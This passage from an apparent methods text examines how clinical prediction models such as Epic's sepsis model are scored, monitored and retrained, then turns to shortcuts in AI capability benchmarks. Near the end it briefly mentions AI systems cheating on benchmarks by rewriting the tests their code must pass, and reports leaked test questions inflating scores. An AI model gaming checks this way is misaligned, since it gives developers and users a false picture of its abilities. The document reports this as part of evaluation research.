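Chen and colleagues correct for this by using the control group to estimate each treated patient's untreated risk. A treated asthmatic with an untreated risk of 30% then counts as 0.3 of a death and 0.7 of a survival, whether or not the patient died. They average this result with another that uses estimated treatment effects. In tests on synthetic and real data, their method identified the better model more reliably than scoring on the control group alone did. But it depends on good estimates of untreated risk and treatment effects, which are hard to get from a small trial.

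### Timing in the first Epic sepsis model

A model can also score well because its predictions arrive too late. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff about sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 during a hospital stay. The first version was a form of logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

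*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest sepsis prediction score before a cut-off time, and repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6.

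| Predictions included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Developers commonly use the method in the second row, because it excludes predictions made after sepsis began. But in 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Once Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after those orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. An alert then meant a 5% chance of sepsis, about the same as for any patient in the study.

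The model's reliance on doctors' suspicions explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay, there are also fewer data to predict from, and sepsis is further away. The scoring method may also have put the model at a disadvantage. Septic patients typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them had more chances to receive a high score.

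For comparison, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any of the clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Most of the Epic model's drop may therefore reflect the harder task, and the rest is consistent with reliance on clinicians' actions. Either way, the Epic model gave staff little help before they had begun to act.

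*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with timing in 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. Among the 2,253 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis but no alert.

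### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which can capture more complicated patterns than logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had each retrained it. They suggest that using antibiotics as inputs contributed to the first version's poor results, and state that the new version addressed earlier concerns about method. The new version may still use some signs of treatment, since its inputs include medications patients have received.

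The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the septic patients the model flagged, the median warning before clinicians' first order was between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

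These results aren't directly comparable with the 0.47 from Michigan, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. But Wong and colleagues also ran the first version in the background on the same patients. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 before patients met the criteria, and the new version did better at every site, including before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. So the improvement is real, but we can't tell from the study which of the changes produced it.

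The new version's alerts were active during the study, which could have helped make its predictions correct. An alert can lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version and the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) supports them. The study ran a locally trained version 2 of the sepsis model on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, with the scores hidden from clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 for the sepsis definition used in training, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two others. Excluding predictions after orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference.

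However, excluding predictions after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75 for the definition used in training. The paper's discussion does not account for this drop when it reports no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis. The drop may not mean the model relies on lactate orders, because the precision of the alerts rose at the same time. Both changes would occur if this comparison covered a sicker group of patients, who are harder to tell apart. Still, the drop is a good reason to test each kind of order separately.

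The model also gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of septic patients at the four systems. A hospital that reads only the AUC would not know that the model can't warn staff about them.

### The cost of false alarms

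The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It can be low even when the AUC is high, because most patients don't have sepsis. When Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that the new version flagged 60% of septic patients, the PPV was between 13% and 26%.

At Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, or 410 in every 10,000. The model would flag 246 of those 410, along with 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. Staff would have to check nearly seven patients without sepsis for every septic patient found, and 164 septic patients would get no alert.

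Each false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Too many false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore the alerts. With these numbers, the alerts do more good than harm only if the harm from one false alarm is less than about 15% of the benefit from one true alarm (246 / 1,630). If clinicians had already recognised half of the 246 septic patients, and alerts for those patients brought no benefit, the limit would fall to about 7.5%. A hospital therefore needs to know how many true alarms come early enough to change care.

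Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more septic patients. Dutta and colleagues found that the PPV never exceeded 50%. At the threshold they considered most balanced, the model flagged 82% of septic patients, but it also flagged 21% of all encounters. They weighed the model's benefits against its drawbacks and found it useful only where a hospital would accept many false alarms to catch one case.

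### Scoring patients or predictions

The new version produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for two days has nearly 200. Most studies reduce these to the patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this with evaluating predictions throughout the stay. It used 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, where clinicians could not see the scores and the hospitals had not retrained the model.

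The patient-level analysis used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. The prediction-level analysis started two hours after admission and moved forward an hour at a time. At each hour, it used the patient's highest score from the previous two hours to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

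Patient-level scoring can make a model look too good because it chooses the eight-hour window by counting back from the outcome, which nobody at the bedside can do. This choice also discards any earlier false alarms from septic patients. Most patients without sepsis also went home within hours, so they had little time to record a high score.

Suppose a patient sets off an alert two hours after admission and another at eight hours, then becomes septic at 12 hours. Patient-level scoring counts one success. Prediction-level scoring counts a false alert at two hours, because sepsis didn't begin within the next eight hours, and a true alert at eight hours. Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after the first. If this hospital mutes them for eight hours, staff see only the false alert. When Tuttle and colleagues added eight-hour muting to their analysis, the average AUC fell to 0.53.

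Other studies found a much smaller gap. In Massachusetts, the AUC was 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues found an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour window. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and then averaged them. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours can raise a model's AUC if it ranks new arrivals above people who have been in hospital for days, an advantage that the hourly method removes.

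The right unit for scoring depends on what staff do with an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, patient-level scoring fits the decision better, provided it counts every alert before sepsis, however early. If a nurse has to respond to each alert, the hospital needs results per prediction, with the same muting settings it will use in practice. At the four health systems, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

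None of these sepsis studies estimates performance under a stated action. If an early antibiotic prevents organ failure, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and a correct early warning then counts as a false alarm. Moving the cut-off earlier doesn't correct this error. Researchers would have to estimate who would have become septic without early treatment, using a trial or the weighting method above.

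### A checklist for scoring

1. Name the action that the prediction assumes, and estimate every score under that action. Report the unweighted scores as well, so that readers can see whether the choice of model depends on the correction.
2. Check how many test patients received that action in each important group, and how large their weights are. If a fixed rule left nobody without treatment, use a trial or a period when the rule wasn't in force.
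3. Find the first recorded sign that someone suspected the outcome, and exclude predictions made after it. Try each sign separately. Compare patients at similar times in their stay, so that longer stays don't give some of them more chances at a high score.
4. Score a simple model that uses no clinician actions in the same way, to see how much harder the task becomes at the earlier cut-off.
5. Count results per patient, per alert or per shift, depending on when staff make the decision, and include any muting.
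6. At the threshold that staff will use, report the cases missed, the false alarms for each true one, and how many true alarms came before clinicians had acted. Include patients for whom the model produced no score in time.

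## Trials, monitoring and retraining after deployment

A score estimated before a model goes into use depends on assumptions about how patients would fare under an untried policy. Once a hospital starts acting on the model, it can observe the results. Recalculating the AUC on the new patients is an unreliable way to check whether the model helps them, because a model can pass this check while causing deaths or fail it while saving lives.

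### Harmful models with good scores

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. They consider a model with one yes-or-no feature, and a rule that treats everyone whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. They define two terms:

- A model is harmful to a group if the group's average outcome is worse under the new rule than under the historical policy.
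- A model is self-fulfilling, at a given threshold, if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

A model can meet both definitions, because one concerns what happens to patients and the other how well the model ranks them. The paper's example is a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to use it less because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, as in the lung cancer example in the section on choosing which outcome to predict.

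With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 1,000 patients with slow tumours | 700 | 700 |
| Survivors among 1,000 patients with fast tumours | 500 | 300 |
| Total deaths | 800 | 1,000 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of survivors with slow tumours and the share of the dead with slow tumours. These shares were 58% and 38% when everyone received radiotherapy, and 70% and 30% under the new rule. The model ranks patients better because the rule shortened the lives of patients the model had already predicted would die.

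If radiotherapy does not affect the survival of patients with slow tumours, the centre could have withdrawn it from them instead. Deaths would have stayed at 800, a thousand people would have avoided the side effects, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. Anyone choosing between the two rules by AUC would pick the one that causes 200 extra deaths.

The main result applies when the historical policy treated everyone or no one, the new rule treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted outcome is good, such as survival, and the treatment harms neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling, however well it ranked patients in the old records. If everyone used to receive the treatment and it helped the group that loses it, the model is also harmful.

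The danger is therefore greatest where a treatment is so scarce or hard to tolerate that doctors reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators in a pandemic, and the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. They don't show that the score has harmed anyone. They calculated results for many combinations of treatment effects and found harmful self-fulfilling models even when none of the treatment effects were extreme. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

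### Reading harm from a change in AUC

In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so the change in AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities:

| Predicted outcome and rule | Historical policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat people likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
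| Good outcome; treat people likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat people at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat people at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy rule belongs in the first row. The last row describes a new preventive drug for people at high risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, the high-risk group's heart attack rate drops closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls. A hospital that treats a falling AUC as a fault could withdraw a successful programme.

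The asthma rule from the invented pneumonia example is harmful but not self-fulfilling, because the model predicted a lower risk for asthmatics, and they died more often than anyone else after the hospital sent them home. The model's AUC falls from 0.525 to about 0.43, so a routine check would flag the model. But the AUC also falls, to 0.5, if the hospital instead gives intensive care to all patients without asthma, which prevents 486 deaths.

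The table can't reliably separate these two cases, because the historical policy, which gave intensive care to most asthmatics but few other patients, was neither "treat everyone" nor "treat no one". An analyst who focuses on the asthmatics will use the third row and correctly conclude that sending them home was harmful, but one who notices that 81% of all patients went without intensive care might use the fourth row and wrongly conclude that the rule was beneficial, when it caused 240 extra deaths.

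Real models also have many features, and doctors don't always follow a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, along with harm to groups that the model's features don't identify. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model deployed without proper evaluation may have caused harm.

### Good calibration before and after

Checking calibration would have exposed the radiotherapy rule, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, a model calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if using it makes no difference to the outcome it predicts.

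If a model is calibrated on data from before deployment, its prediction for each group equals the group's outcome rate in that data. If it is also calibrated on data from after deployment, the same prediction equals the new rate. The two rates must then be equal, so either the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated on both sets of data is not useful for treatment decisions.

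That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem only concerns the predicted outcome. If a model led the centre to stop giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours, it would spare them the side effects and stay perfectly calibrated. In a model with many features, a treatment could also lower the risk for half of the patients with a given score and raise it equally for the other half, which would leave the average for that score unchanged.

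A mismatch between predictions and outcomes after deployment is informative but hard to interpret. For a model calibrated on the old records, comparing predictions with new outcomes amounts to comparing patients before and after deployment. If survival among patients with fast-growing tumours drops from 50% to 30%, the decision rule may be the cause, but so may a change in referrals or in another treatment.

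### Retraining on a model's own effects

Developers usually respond to declining accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warn that this may be a mistake, because the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

Suppose 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a 30% risk of death under usual care, and the other 9,000 have a 5% risk. A model learns these figures, and staff give extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The treatment cuts the high-risk group's death rate to 8%. After each period, the hospital retrains the model on that period's records.

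| Period | Predicted risk, high-risk group | Extra treatment? | Deaths among all 10,000 | AUC of the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 30% | Yes | 530 | 0.53 |
| Second model | 8% | No | 750 | 0.66 |
| Third model | 30% | Yes | 530 | 0.53 |

Before the first model is deployed, 750 patients die. Using the model prevents 220 of those deaths, which lowers its AUC from 0.66 on the old records to 0.53. The retrained model then predicts that the high-risk patients are at fairly low risk, so staff stop treating them and the deaths return. The AUC returns to 0.66 as well, which makes the retraining look like a success. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, except that the treatment that makes patients look safe is now prompted by the first model instead of the doctors' own judgement.

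Adding the old data doesn't necessarily help. If developers combine the records from before the first model with those from when it was in use, the high-risk group's recorded risk is 19%, still below the threshold.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model's threshold to flag 90% of the patients who had the outcome, and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it did not flag.

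A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% if developers built it after the hospital had started using a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using the kidney injury model had changed the data used to train the new death model. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

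The study used real admissions but simulated the responses to the models. Hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much good that will do, so the size of the loss at any given hospital is uncertain. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions.

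With such records, analysts can account for the model's influence as part of the historical treatment policy and estimate risk without the extra treatment. The records wouldn't be enough in the example, because every high-risk patient received extra treatment while the first model was in use, so there are no untreated high-risk patients from that period to compare them with.

### Stable models and good models

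*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of these loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's weights, and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is

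PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases that the model will face. This leads to two different goals:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that result from its own use. Retraining it on those data returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data that its own use would produce.

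One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are risky and half are safe, with default rates of 70% and 30% if the bank charges everyone the same interest rate. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for risky applicants and 0.5 − θ for safe ones. The bank sets interest rates based on these predictions, which changes the actual default rates to 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

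A model trained on the old records predicts that 70% of risky applicants will default, but once the bank uses it, 74% do. Repeated retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where it matches the actual rate and the model is stable. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, although only 76.7% default when the bank uses it. Its exaggerated predictions push the default rates of risky and safe applicants further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

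Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data change only slightly when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The hospital example fails the last condition, because treatment stops for the whole high-risk group as soon as its predicted risk drops below 20%.

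Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that neither property implies the other in general. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops methods that reduce performative risk directly instead of relying on repeated retraining.

When ℓ measures prediction error, even an optimal model can be terrible for the people it affects. In the hypothetical ECMO case from the section on finding traces of past decisions, the retrained model predicted 0% survival for transplant patients because the hospital had denied them ECMO. That prediction is stable and, for these patients, optimal, because its error is zero. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the hospital would never find out if ECMO improved enough to save such patients.

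Developers could choose a loss function ℓ that counts deaths instead of prediction errors. They would then need to know how many people would die if each possible model were used, which is a question about intervention in Pearl's sense. Answering it requires an experiment or the assumptions described in the section on estimating risk under a stated action.

### Testing a model by using it

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians, wards or hospitals have access to the model, then compare the outcomes of all their patients. The difference in outcomes reflects how clinicians respond to the predictions, including when they ignore them. In the radiotherapy example, researchers could see the rule's harm without calculating an AUC, because the death rate would be 50% in centres that used the rule and 40% in the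 others.

When a trial randomises individual patients, a doctor who sees alerts for some of them may learn to recognise the same problem in others, which makes the two arms of the trial more alike. Randomising whole groups of clinicians reduces this effect, but it requires more patients because patients at the same hospital resemble one another.

Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are often costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They may also sometimes be unethical, and results from one hospital may not apply to another. A systematic review of published advice, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, still recommends assessing the impact of models that guide decisions, ideally before hospitals adopt them. A model that only informs patients, for example about their chance of a successful pregnancy,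 may not need this assessment.

A hospital group that has already decided to adopt a model can introduce it in stages. If six hospitals start in random order, two months apart, researchers can compare those that have the model with those still waiting for it. They need to compare hospitals in the same month, since outcomes may be changing everywhere for other reasons. This avoids keeping the model from half the hospitals for years, but the comparison ends once every hospital has it.

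A hospital that retrains its model needs an ongoing comparison group. It can randomly select a small group of patients whose clinicians receive no predictions and provide usual care. Suppose the hospital in the retraining example does this for 100 of its 1,000 high-risk patients. About 30 of them die, so the estimated risk is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 40%. That is precise enough to show that these patients are still in danger without the extra treatment.

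Developers have to keep the held-back patients separate when they retrain. Of the 100 held-back patients, 30 die, and of the other 900, 72 die. Pooling the two groups gives a death rate of 10.2%, which would again put everyone below the 20% threshold. Holding patients back also raises an ethical problem, because the extra treatment would have prevented about 22 of the 30 deaths. It is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the model helps. Once a trial has shown a large benefit, a hospital might hold back only patients near the threshold, where it is less clear who should be treated.

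### What tests of deployed systems have found

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a simple alert in a randomised trial of 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. The alert appeared when a clinician opened the record of a patient whose blood tests met the standard criteria for acute kidney injury. It reported a current condition rather than a forecast, so the trial tested whether accurate information improves outcomes when clinicians are free to decide what to do with it. There was reason to expect an improvement, since fewer than half of such patients have the condition noted in their records.

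Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% under usual care. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians responded slightly to the alerts, ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% under usual care, and documenting the injury more often. A median of seven clinicians received the alerts for each patient, and some probably treated patients in both groups, which may have hidden a small effect.

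At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. The researchers had planned to analyse each hospital separately and only thought of grouping them by teaching status after seeing the results, so chance could explain part of the difference. The measured changes in care didn't seem to explain it. The trial had gone ahead without patients' consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. The deaths are a good reason not to make the same assumption about future alerts.

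Wilson later led another trial, with more than 5,000 patients, in which the alerts identified patients taking drugs that could worsen their kidney injury. Clinicians stopped these drugs significantly more often, and outcomes improved in one subgroup (Zoler, 2022, *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*). That is weaker evidence than an improvement across all patients, but it suggests that alerts are more likely to help when they are tied to a specific action.

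Schools have had similar results with forecasts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a prediction of whether each student in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the system using data on more than 200,000 students. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

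To estimate whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just above or below a cut-off. These students were nearly identical but had different labels. Being placed in a higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 12%, so the labels may have helped or had no effect. The method can't measure the effect on students far from the cut-offs, including those at the highest risk.

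One possible reason for the uncertain effect is that schools didn't know what to do with the predictions. The department advised them to attend to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Without such records, it is also hard to tell how much the 70% graduation rate already reflects extra help.

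Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that individual predictions weren't needed to choose which students to help. Information about schools and districts alone would have identified a group at least as suitable, provided that the help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers caution against applying this finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

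They also describe two randomised trials of early-warning systems in other schools. One, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. The other followed 41 schools for two years and had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to provide much evidence about graduation, and schools in the larger one struggled to put the system into practice.

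The evidence for a sepsis alert system called TREWS is more encouraging. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites research linking it to fewer deaths in hospital and less organ failure. Its alerts made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so. Unlike the kidney alert, these warnings led to a treatment clinicians could give at once.

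### Monitoring when treatment changes the outcome

A trial measures a model's effect over a limited period, but the patients, the data and the clinicians' trust in the model may all change afterwards. TREWS estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Once clinicians act on its warnings, many of the patients with the highest predictions no longer receive only standard care, so nobody can observe what would have happened to them if they had.

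A simple solution is to monitor only the patients who received standard care. Feng and colleagues show that this can work for calibration but not for the AUC. In the earlier example, a hospital has 1,000 patients at 30% risk and 9,000 at 5%. If staff give extra treatment to a random 80% of the high-risk group, 200 high-risk patients still receive standard care. Of these, 60 die, so the model's prediction of 30% is still right. But the AUC among all patients receiving standard care falls from 0.66 to 0.55, only because most high-risk patients are no longer in the sample.

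Calibration among patients under standard care reliably indicates a change in the model's performance if either of two conditions holds. The first is that treatment assignment is ignorable, given the model's prediction and any other recorded factors that influence treatment.

The second condition allows doctors to use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors choose the sickest patients for treatment from a group with a predicted risk of 30%, so only 22% of those left under standard care die. If that death rate later rises to 27% and the gap is still 8 points, the untreated risk of the whole group has risen from 30% to 35%. The condition would fail if doctors began using a new blood test to choose whom to treat, because the gap would then change.

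Their method keeps a running total of evidence that outcomes no longer match the expected pattern, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. It doesn't require an estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, which is hard to get when clinicians' trust in the model is changing. But it needs enough patients who receive standard care. If clinicians trust the model so much that they treat nearly everyone it flags, a fault may take much longer to detect.

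Hospitals that retrain a model also have to keep the data for updating separate from the data for monitoring. Otherwise, the outcomes used to judge the model will already have influenced its predictions. Feng and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when they left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they retrained it continually. Retraining can therefore be the right response when the patients have changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

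Monitoring should also track how often clinicians follow the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that if clinicians usually follow it, poor apparent accuracy could be a sign of success. But the asthma rule would also look inaccurate if clinicians usually followed it, so a hospital needs to look at how many patients died in each group, and preferably compare them with similar patients whose clinicians didn't have the model.

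### What regulators require

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, regulators' guidance on medical AI focuses on whether models keep predicting well. The US Food and Drug Administration's guiding principles call for monitoring after deployment, and the European Medicines Agency recommends planning it in advance. Such monitoring wouldn't necessarily catch the radiotherapy rule, because its AUC rises after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's later performance.

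Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, education, employment and lending. If such a system keeps learning after it goes into use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

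The duty fits a hospital model that is repeatedly retrained on data affected by its own outputs. It fits the radiotherapy rule less well, because that model doesn't learn after deployment and causes harm through a fixed threshold. The article's general requirement that a system stay appropriately accurate throughout its life doesn't clearly cover that harm either, since the model's ranking of patients improves.

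As adopted in 2024, the Act set its rules for most high-risk uses to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check which dates are in force for their type of system.

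## Whether capability benchmarks reward shortcuts

Developers use benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, to show what an AI system can do. Benchmarks have the same weakness as held-out hospital records. If the test questions come from the same process as the training questions, a pattern that predicts the answers in one set will usually predict them in the other, even if it is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

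Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a quirk of wording points to the right answer in 900 of them. One system has learned only the quirk, while another works out each answer and gets 10% wrong, whatever the wording. Both score 90%. On the 100 questions where the quirk points to the wrong answer, the first system gets none right and the second gets 90, but the total scores don't show this difference. Another thousand questions written in the same way would give the same result. The two systems tie in this example, but on the old pneumonia records, the model that would have sent asthmatics home scored higher than the useful one.

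Training can strengthen the shortcut too. Developers often train language models by rewarding right answers, and Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, point out that a model gets the same reward for a right answer even if it reached it by treating a correlation as an effect. They prove this for a case in which a hidden cause influences both X and Y, while X has no effect on Y. Rewards based only on the observed X and Y don't correct a model that treats X as a cause of Y. Correcting it would require data on what happens when someone sets X.

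### Leaked questions and cheating

A system can also get an undeserved score because its developers trained it on the test questions, or because it cheats, for example by rewriting the tests that its code has to pass. Testing with new questions makes memorised answers useless, and limiting what a system can access makes cheating harder. Neither measure stops a system from relying on a cue that also appears in the new questions, which is the main concern here.

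Leaked questions can account for a large part of a benchmark score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. After answering a question, some models went on to write out other questions from the same test set, along with the answers. When the researchers counted all of these reproduced questions as wrong, the average score of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less. The adjusted scores may be too low, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them before.

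To measure the effect of exposure, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new four-option programming tasks for *LeakScale*. Each correct answer depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Two versions of each language model learned different halves of the facts, so for every task only one version had seen the fact. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from the 25% expected from guessing. Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the gain, so rewording leaked questions doesn't remove the advantage of exposure.

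Ordinary prediction models have a similar problem when developers prepare the data before setting aside a test set. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared correct and faulty procedures on eight datasets. AUC rose an average of 2.4 points when the test outcomes influenced how the developer converted categories into numbers, 1.9 when they influenced the choice of features, and 1.5 when a fifth of the test cases also appeared in the training set. Using the test cases' features, but not their outcomes, to rescale the data or fill in missing values made almost no difference.

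### Causal questions that don't require causal reasoning

CLadder, a program that Jin and colleagues released in 2023, was meant to prevent memorisation by generating new yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Each question includes a description of which variables influence which, and usually some probabilities. In one example, an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring.

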